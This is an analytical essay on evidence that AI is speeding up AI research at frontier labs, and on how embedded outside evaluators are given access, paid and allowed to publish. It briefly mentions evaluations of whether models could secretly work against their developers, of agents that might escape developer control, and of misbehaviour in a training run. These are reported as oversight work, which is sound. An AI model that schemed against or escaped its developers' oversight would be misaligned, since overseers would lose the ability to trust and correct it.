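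Todd gave no formula for this step, but raising the productivity figure to the power of 0.39 reproduces the result (1.6^0.39 ≈ 1.2). The table uses the same conversion for other estimates.

| Productivity estimate | Where it comes from | Implied overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | Greenblatt, as given by Todd in May | 1.2x |
| Over 2x | METR staff note, July | Over 1.3x |
| 4x | Anthropic staff poll, March | 1.7x |
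| 12x | Anthropic staff polls, October | 2.6x |

By this conversion, METR's October result corresponds to researchers being about 4 times as productive. That is far above Greenblatt's 1.6x, but only a third of what Anthropic's staff were reporting by then. Todd was right to discount the staff's answers, and he may even have been right about May, if AI's contribution grew quickly over the summer. The July estimate was higher than Greenblatt's, but it was the opinion of one METR researcher, Thomas Kwa, and some of his colleagues disagreed with it. Claude had checked the maths, but no second person had.

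Todd's analysis of revenue shows that total growth can speed up even when no company's growth rate changes. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3–4x a year and Anthropic 10x. If one hypothetical firm has sales of 90 that grow 3.5x a year and another has sales of 10 that grow 10x a year, their combined sales grow about 4.2x in the first year, 5.1x in the second and 6.6x in the third.

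Todd also said in advance which results would change his mind. One was Mythos Preview's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes at a given success rate. A horizon of about six hours at 80% success would have meant six months of progress in two months. Naam's September essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* reports that METR measured about three hours. That is half of Todd's threshold but three times the one hour he gave for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Anyone who relied on this test would have become somewhat more sceptical during the months when, by METR's account, Anthropic was pulling ahead.

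### Why the public frontier looked normal

In April, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures, but attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and not to AI doing research. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best released models had been gaining 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, and in 2026 they still looked close to that trend.

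This doesn't contradict METR, because a chart of the best released model from any company can fail to show that a company behind the leader has sped up. In an invented example, the leader has 100 points and gains 14 a year. A rival with 92 points speeds up from 10 points a year to 19, so it closes the gap by 5 points a year and catches up in about 19 months. Until then, the best score on the chart keeps rising by 14 points a year, although the rival has nearly doubled its pace. If the rival also keeps its best models in-house, the chart will take even longer to show the change.

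Epoch AI's trend was therefore good evidence about the public frontier but weak evidence about any single company. Commentators who used it to argue that AI had not sped up research drew a stronger conclusion than it supported.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, accepted in September that AI was helping to improve AI, but he claimed that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

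A simplified model, which is not Naam's own calculation, shows how this relates to METR's finding. Let each point of progress that people make enable AI to add r further points, and let each of those enable r more. If r is less than 1,

total progress = 1 + r + r² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r).

A loop that needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself has an r of 0.1 to 0.2, which multiplies progress by about 1.1 to 1.25. This is close to what Todd and Greenblatt thought. An AI contribution of 1.6x to 1.7x implies an r of about 0.4. If METR is right, the loop was two to four times as strong as Naam's figure suggests. It would still have to become about 2.5 times stronger to sustain itself, so METR's finding is compatible with Naam's main conclusion.

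The model treats r as fixed, but much of the disagreement is about how it will change. Better models should raise it, and harder problems should lower it. Noahpinion's November summary of the debate, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues, in contrast, that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI suddenly became very good, because both allow thousands of rounds of practice with checkable answers. Checking a formal proof takes little computing power, but checking an idea about training may take thousands of chips for days, so Patel's argument is stronger for research that small experiments can settle.

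Naam's other evidence was OpenAI's data on delegated research tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimated that the longest tasks they could complete with 80% success would take a person roughly 15 minutes. From benchmark scores, he would have expected task lengths of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. He concluded that real research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks suggest.

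Some of this gap comes from how METR measures task length. It times generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledged in a later post that a specialist may be up to 10 times faster. Mythos Preview's measured three hours is 12 times OpenAI's 15 minutes, so this difference in speed could explain most of that gap. It could not explain all of the gaps that Naam reported in November, when he put the real horizon at 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, because the benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long.

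Naam also pointed out that Anthropic's automation index showed no cases of AI completing research tasks autonomously. This counts against full RSI but is weak evidence about the pace, because an agent that needs help every 15 minutes can still save a researcher a lot of time. METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mostly by assisting people.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, made a similar argument in June in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*. He wrote that all Anthropic had shown was "just faster coding — entirely under human control." METR's findings five months later still broadly fitted his point about human control. But he didn't estimate there how much the faster coding would speed up AI progress, so METR's figure can't be used to test his view of the pace.

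### AI 2027 graded by its own authors

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) reports that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

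The group chose, weighted and scored the indicators. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about compute. The group thought this gave compute too much weight, so it averaged over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The choice of method changes the forecast. The scenario ends about 33 months after its publication. At 65% of the pace, it would end after about 51 months, in mid-2029, and at 84%, after about 39 months, in mid-2028.

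Individual results varied a lot:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.
- Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of one trajectory from the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory in its published graph, which contained an error.

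The most disputed grade was for uplift, which is how much AI speeds up AI software research. The newsletter Second Thoughts called uplift the most important part of the forecast and noted that its grade was only 17%. The forecasters replied that the grade was low mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. Suppose a forecaster thinks uplift is 1.20x and predicts 1.40x by the end of the year, but later decides that it started at 1.05x and reached 1.23x. Uplift has made 15% of the predicted gain if measured from the original starting point (0.03 ÷ 0.20), but 90% if measured from the revised one (0.18 ÷ 0.20).

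The AI Futures Project thought its grading method was arguably too harsh on the scenario. It deserves credit for publishing the harsh grade, and for a spreadsheet that lets anyone change the weights. But nobody can observe uplift directly, so the forecasters graded their uplift forecast against their own later opinion. A neutral grader would use someone else's estimate or leave uplift ungraded. They would also fix the weights before seeing the results, score the graph that readers saw, and drop predictions that were already true when the scenario appeared. The Project admits that at least one was. Comparing the scenario with a simple extrapolation of existing trends would also help, since a forecast that does no better than the extrapolation adds little.

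*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) shows part of how outsiders could judge progress credibly. It grades another well-known forecast of rapid progress, rating three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to shift the standards later. Deciding which predictions counted as major was still a matter of judgment.

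Some of the grades for *AI 2027* later improved. A few months after the original exercise, Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said that company valuations, which he had graded at 44% of the predicted pace, were about on trend and that revenue was ahead. In November the group said that, if METR was right, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

That comparison also requires a conversion, because the scenario had AI speeding up software research by 1.9x at the end of 2026, whereas METR estimated the pace of all progress in Anthropic's models. If half of that progress came from growing compute, which AI did not speed up, an overall effect of 1.6x would require a 2.2x speed-up in software research (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.6). A different share for compute would change how far the scenario appears to lag behind events.

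### How a panel's forecasts turned out

A larger group of forecasters was no better at getting every measure right. AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends, asked people to forecast AI progress for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written jointly with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, analysed the answers. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

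The same forecasters overestimated progress on a coding test and greatly underestimated sales. A critic could cite the first result to argue that forecasters exaggerate progress, or the second to argue that they understate it. Neither question was about how much AI was speeding up research, so even good answers to both would have been only indirect evidence of skill at judging RSI.

### Several opinions from one set of data

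Agreement between commentators is weaker evidence when they all start from the same company's figures. Todd contrasted two readings of Mythos Preview. Outside estimates gave it a score of about 161 on Epoch AI's index, in line with the existing trend, while Anthropic's own index showed six months of progress in two. A commenter pointed out that both readings relied on Anthropic's data, because Naam had charted the first by converting Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale. Todd had also heard that 161 was slightly too high, because Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of an older Claude model.

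Conversions like this leave a lot of room for judgement. Todd used Anthropic's index to estimate that Mythos Preview's time horizon at 50% success was around 40 hours. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also used the index and got 87 hours, by adding 2.86 doublings to a starting point of 12 hours. The two estimates differ by about a factor of two, and both would be wrong if Anthropic's scores were wrong.

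Agreement among analysts is weaker evidence when they share a source. Suppose a listener starts with even odds that a company's pace has doubled, and three analysts each report that it has. Each would report a doubling 80% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. If they used independent data, the odds rise to (0.8 ÷ 0.3)³, or about 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. If all three read the same company chart in the same way, the second and third reports add no information, and the odds rise only to 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%.

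Sceptics depend on company data just as much. Naam's case relied on OpenAI's success rates, and he adjusted the later ones himself to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He barely used Anthropic's data because, he wrote, Anthropic had not released anything as detailed. METR had better access than any of them, but its main published estimate still used Anthropic's own index.

### What commentators stand to gain

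A commentator's incentives come mostly from his audience and reputation, since he has no share offering to promote and no safety threshold that would force him to spend money. Naam asks his readers to become paying subscribers, and a newsletter with a surprising thesis probably attracts more of them than one that calls the evidence unclear. Groups that work on AI risk have a different problem, since their donors and staff are likely to believe the danger is near.

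Prior commitments may matter more than money. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus argued in 2025 that METR's chart of time horizons was based on a flawed premise, though he praised the care that had gone into the tasks. When Anthropic reported much faster coding in June 2026, he accepted that the progress was real but credited it to the software and symbolic tools around the models. He wrote that pure deep learning had "largely hit a wall," as he had always said it would without such help. He may be right, but a thesis that fits both slow and fast progress is hard to test with data about pace.

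Commentators do have one advantage over companies: they usually work in the open. Todd's readers could find the shared source behind his two charts because he had linked his argument to published figures. Second Thoughts corrected its article after the *AI 2027* team replied to it. Usually only employees can spot errors in a company's internal estimates.

### A test that would need no company data

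Outsiders could also run their own tests of AI agents instead of interpreting company figures. For example, a university group could give agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and ask the papers' authors to judge the results.

This design would avoid several problems with the companies' own measurements. Outsiders would choose the questions. People would judge the answers, so a model could not favour those from its own model family. The agents also could not recall the answers from a published paper.

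But two cases would prove little. Agents that produce acceptable research half the time would fail both cases 25% of the time, and agents that succeed 75% of the time would fail both about 6% of the time. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the success rate would be at most about 10 percentage points, though finding that many willing authors would be hard. Researchers may also judge attempts at a question unusually strictly when they have worked on it for months themselves. The test would also measure only whether agents can do open-ended research alone, not how much they speed up people who use them. An AI that fails alone may still halve the time a good researcher needs, so even a low success rate would be compatible with METR's estimate.

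### Who changed their mind

Greenblatt changed his mind the most openly. According to thezvi, he had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. 80,000 Hours reports that after reading METR's findings he said he had been seriously wrong, and called them a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. METR's best estimate is well above his range, but its findings don't completely rule out his expectation. If Anthropic's true acceleration were 1.3x, the bottom of METR's wider range, and AI had caused 80% of it, AI's effect would be about 1.24x, which is within his range.

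The *AI 2027* group also revised its forecasts. During 2025 it had come to expect slower progress. Zvi writes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group with Lifland, had put the chance of the kind of acceleration that followed at only about 4%. Lifland moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027, and named METR's report as the biggest single reason. One 4% event doesn't prove that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, because about one in 25 such events should happen. But it favours a forecaster who had given it 40% over one who had given it 4%, by ten to one.

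Todd's expectations also seem to have shifted. In May he estimated that an intelligence explosion was three to four years away if existing trends continued, or one to two if they accelerated. By November he was extrapolating from Anthropic's automation data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. This extrapolation is fragile because the share of work that is automated can rise steeply and then level off.

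thezvi made only minor updates and was surprised that others were surprised. Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5x in September, above the top of Greenblatt's range, and he thought people should have believed what the companies were telling them. In this case he was probably right that outsiders discounted the companies too heavily. As a general rule, though, believing company statements would also have meant accepting the 4x and 12x from staff polls.

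Naam did not change his main conclusion. In his November post he accepted that Anthropic had accelerated, but thought much of this was catching up. He also cited Imas and Garicano's finding that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but spending also pays for staff, data and experiments, so the two findings may be compatible. Naam added that the gap between benchmarks and real research at OpenAI had widened from June to October, whereas he would expect it to narrow if AI were about to take over that research.

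Naam also called it "irresponsible" for Anthropic to make METR redact its most compelling evidence while saying it would soon reach a threshold where AI doubles its pace of progress. The people who changed their minds mostly did so because they trusted METR's judgement of evidence they couldn't see. Naam wants Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's, so that he and others can judge for themselves.

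## Embedded evaluators, their access and their funding

Whether outsiders should trust an evaluator's judgement of secret evidence depends partly on what the evaluator may see, who pays it and what it may publish. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. By December Anthropic had largely kept this promise with one group, METR, while OpenAI had signed agreements that fell well short of what it had promised.

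### From pledges to agreements

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to admit embedded evaluators and proposed that every frontier company give them "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and whether its models behave as intended. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

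The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, is much less demanding. CNBC (2026) reports that this voluntary, one-page document encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". It doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so a company could probably satisfy the clause by hiring a firm to test one model for a week.

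The table lists the arrangements the two companies had announced by the end of November. Anthropic's terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and most of OpenAI's come from documents quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, six staff | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
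| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model tests, alignment and safeguards | Early stage, with narrower access and publication rights than METR |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | One chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a broader study of monitoring still needs agreement |
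| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; pre-approved staff |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

None of OpenAI's four assessments covers how fast its models are improving or how much AI contributes to that. METR's work at Anthropic seems to be the only published outside assessment of research acceleration at any AI company. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but the pilot dealt with AI agents that might escape their developers' control. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that AI companies should rely on independent evaluators,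 according to Ghaffary, but Meta doesn't appear to have made a comparable appointment since. xAI has given METR access and tokens for METR's own research, which isn't the same as letting METR assess the company.

### What an evaluator can see

METR's six embedded staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval.

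This exception probably matters little for many safety questions, but it could matter a lot for judging how much progress is due to AI. Suppose a developer gains 9 extra points a year on a capability index, and 4 of them come from a new architecture that its staff designed without AI. An evaluator who can't examine the architecture may credit those 4 points to AI. Staff could tell the evaluator that the design was important, but the evaluator couldn't verify it.

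OpenAI gives its assessors model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training data and conversations with the researchers responsible. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors get the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Von Arx thinks employees matter because they tell an evaluator what it is missing. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

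An approved list of interviewees can hide a problem even if the company draws it up in good faith. If 5% of staff know about a serious flaw in an internal measurement, an evaluator who interviews 20 people at random has a 64% chance of meeting at least one of them (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the company instead lists the people who know the official documentation best, and only 1% of that group know about the flaw, the chance falls to 18%.

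Time also limits access. OpenAI gave two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research two days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and later extended this to six days over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic took eleven weeks and could not have been done in six days.

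In October, the day before Anthropic announced METR's access, METR set out what it thinks evaluators need. It asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It said evaluators running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Its arrangement with Anthropic comes fairly close to this. At OpenAI, METR has agreed to a narrower study than the one it proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.

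### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

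OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their open letter. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it remains committed to outside assessors (full statement in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

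Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the former employees have an interest in defending their own account. Both sides could be describing the same conversations, if the researchers thought METR needed certain information and OpenAI thought the researchers had no authority to share it.

Whoever is right, an employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with METR will probably say less to the next evaluator, especially if it is unclear which rule those colleagues broke. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. This could be a serious loss for a study of acceleration, because staff know things that benchmarks don't record, such as whether a result came from AI or from a person's idea. A lab would reduce the problem by listing in writing what employees may not discuss and permitting everything else,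 roughly as Anthropic's rules for METR do.

### Who chooses the questions

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has previously worked with control their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. OpenAI gives METR similar freedom, but only within one training run. Access to one run may suit a search for misbehaviour, but it can't show acceleration, which is a change across many models.

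thezvi notes that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. They also leave out the claim to have built a research intern. Goodfire's work looks to him much like a contract job for OpenAI, though he welcomes the extra help and thinks all four groups are good choices.

Both companies also choose who evaluates them, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI often approves individual members of the teams. A company has good reasons to vet people who will see its secrets. But an evaluator who can be turned down has some reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult, even if the company never mentions it.

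### Who controls publication

Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports. By 8 October Anthropic had become more open, according to one of Reuters' sources, and a week later it announced three tiers of access. Only evaluators in the lowest tier need approval to publish. Anthropic can require those in the upper two tiers to make redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. Those evaluators may say publicly whether they think a redaction was justified, as long as they don't reveal what it covers.

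A company with the right to approve reports can mislead readers even when every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators write five favourable reports and five critical ones, and the company approves all the favourable ones but only one of the critical ones. Readers see six reports, five of them favourable, and may conclude that the company is doing well. A right to redact does less damage if the evaluator can say that something is missing. Readers of METR's November report knew that Anthropic had removed much of the evidence, and could lower their confidence accordingly. By contrast, METR could state in its *Frontier Risk Report* that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Readers can trust that assurance only if the evaluator is also free to say when important evidence has been removed.

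Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal.

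This rule protects OpenAI from an employee who is confident but wrong. But much of the useful evidence about acceleration is opinion and can't be confirmed. Under Apollo's terms, METR could have published the Anthropic researcher's remark about trying ten ideas on Claude only if Anthropic had confirmed it or METR had found independent proof.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. This delay makes sense for a security hole, which an attacker could exploit as soon as the report appeared. A measurement of research speed contains nothing to fix, so delaying publication would only make it less current.

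The wish to be invited back puts a subtler pressure on evaluators. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and stood by their findings. They also admitted that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it. This admission is unusually frank and makes the report more believable, but it also means that formal editorial independence doesn't guarantee that an evaluator writes what it would have written if its access were secure. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside.

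### The case for secrecy

The companies have a reasonable case for keeping some evidence private, because some of it could help competitors and some safety findings could help people misuse a model. Evaluators who move between companies might also carry secrets with them, perhaps without meaning to. Reuters reports that the parties have discussed having company employees watch embedded teams work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

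Secrecy can also help a company assess itself honestly. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, part of a US government agency's report, acknowledges that pressure to accept outside scrutiny may discourage rigorous self-examination. For example, an engineer may leave doubts out of her notes if she expects strangers to read them. The agency still considered self-assessment unlikely to be enough, because companies may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would.

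Evaluators generally don't demand that companies publish everything. In an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, evaluators listed independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. In its October proposals, METR likewise accepts redactions but insists on openness about them. METR also keeps its embedded team's work at Anthropic from its other staff, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This shows that an evaluator can protect secrets without giving the company control over conclusions.

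Some of the proposed protections would make evaluators' work harder. An interview is no longer private if a company employee sits in on it. Barring evaluators from working at two companies would make it harder to find out whether Anthropic's acceleration was partly catching up, since someone has to compare its internal records with a rival's. Two separate teams could each publish a slope, but they would need to agree on the tests and the method beforehand.

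Evaluators also have secrets, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect their privacy particularly badly. A company that sees an evaluator's test questions could train its next model to answer them. The paper explores cryptography and special hardware that might let an evaluator test a model without either side revealing everything to the other. These tools would help an evaluator rerun a benchmark on a secret model, but they seem much less useful for judging why a research team became faster, which requires someone to read documents and ask questions.

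### Accenture, METR and the question of money

Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. It would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, and acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund such evaluations.

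Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners, running a joint business group under an agreement announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The evaluators' open letter says an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the company it assesses, and Accenture doesn't meet that condition. Anthropic later listed four conditions of its own for evaluators: expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and financial and operational independence. It is hard to see how Accenture currently meets the last one.

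Faculty's staff won't necessarily soften their findings. Accenture is a large company that could survive losing one client, and the arrangement is not exclusive, so ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* expects it to do similar work for other developers. A reputation for either honesty or being easy to work with might help Accenture win that work, and readers can't tell which one it is trying to earn.

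METR relies on donations instead. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. METR had said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. Money is therefore probably no longer its main constraint.

There may be too few qualified people to embed evaluators at every major lab. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so placing six people at each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would take 30, or more than 60% of its workforce. A cooling-off period would raise the number needed.

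METR also depends on access that companies can withdraw. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier account of its work, said that METR did not yet have formal arrangements and access commitments from AI companies. It now has such an arrangement with Anthropic, which is progress, but Anthropic offered it voluntarily and could presumably let it lapse. Donations protect METR from losing income after a harsh report, but a company could still withhold the evidence METR needs for its next one.

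A common fund is one way to separate evaluators from the companies' money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the fund select and pay assessors instead of the individual company. It compares contributions of roughly $10 million to $50 million with what large listed companies pay their financial auditors. These contributions would be about 0.05% of the $19 billion to $100 billion in capital spending it assumes for the leading AI companies. The companies could easily afford this, so the main obstacle would be getting them to give up the choice of evaluator.

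### A field experiment on auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on this choice comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to test a different system for two years on 233 plants, chosen at random from a group of 473.

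Under these rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Independent teams then went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), while back-checks put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings lay just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more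 honestly under the new one, so the difference came mainly from incentives rather than the auditors' character.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the effect of central payment alone is unknown. It also seems wrong to assume that AI evaluators are as unreliable as Gujarat's old auditors. METR has published criticism of Anthropic several times, and no one has shown that METR falsified a result. A narrow scope or a softened tone is a more likely problem in AI evaluations, and either is harder to detect than a false number.

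The basic lesson about incentives should still apply. An evaluator who depends on a company for future pay or access has a reason to please it. A common fund would remove the dependence on the company for pay, but not for access. Gujarat's plants were legally required to accept an audit, but without a similar law, an AI company can refuse an assigned evaluator it dislikes. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Clubic reports that Anthropic itself considers the comparison imperfect.

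Random assignment would also work less well because it needs a good supply of auditors with similar skills, and very few groups can currently judge how fast a frontier developer is progressing. If only three qualify, a company has a one-in-three chance of getting the one it prefers. Conflicts of interest could easily reduce the list to two or one. A fund could instead choose the evaluator it thought best for each job, which would at least take the decision away from the company.

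Back-checks are harder for AI research than for chimney smoke, which a second team can measure again with the same instrument. A second team could recompute the acceleration from the same internal scores or retest a few of the models, but estimating how much AI had contributed takes judgement. For that step, the team could only see whether another group of experts reached a similar answer. Each additional team would also give more people access to the company's secrets. One compromise would be to preserve the data and let a second team repeat the analysis a year later, when the secrets had lost much of their commercial value. The result would come too late to affect decisions about those models, but an evaluator who knew that someone would check the work would have a good reason to be careful.

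Secrecy may be less of an obstacle to credible evaluation than it seems. Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to the regulator, which could penalise plants, and their honesty did not depend on the public reading every measurement. But as far as anyone has disclosed, no outside body with similar power has seen METR's full report on Anthropic.

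## What disclosure rules could reveal about the timing of capability jumps

Most of what outsiders learned in 2026 about the pace of research at Anthropic and OpenAI came from information the companies chose to release. A disclosure law can require them to release such information. How early the law would reveal a capability jump depends largely on what triggers a report, because a company can use its strongest models in-house for months before anyone outside can test them.

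### Four triggers

A law can require a report when a company releases a model, when a model crosses a threshold, after an incident, or on a fixed date. In a hypothetical case, a company finishes training a model in early January, and the model is far better than the company's earlier progress would suggest. The company uses the model for its own research, has a serious security incident with it in June, and releases it in September.

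| Trigger | When the report arrives | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, with 15 days to report | Late January | The company believes a model has crossed the line |
| Calendar, every three months | Around the start of April | Whatever the form asks about, including "no change" |
| Incident, with 15 days to report | June or early July | The model can cause a certain kind of damage |
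| Release | September | The abilities of the released model |

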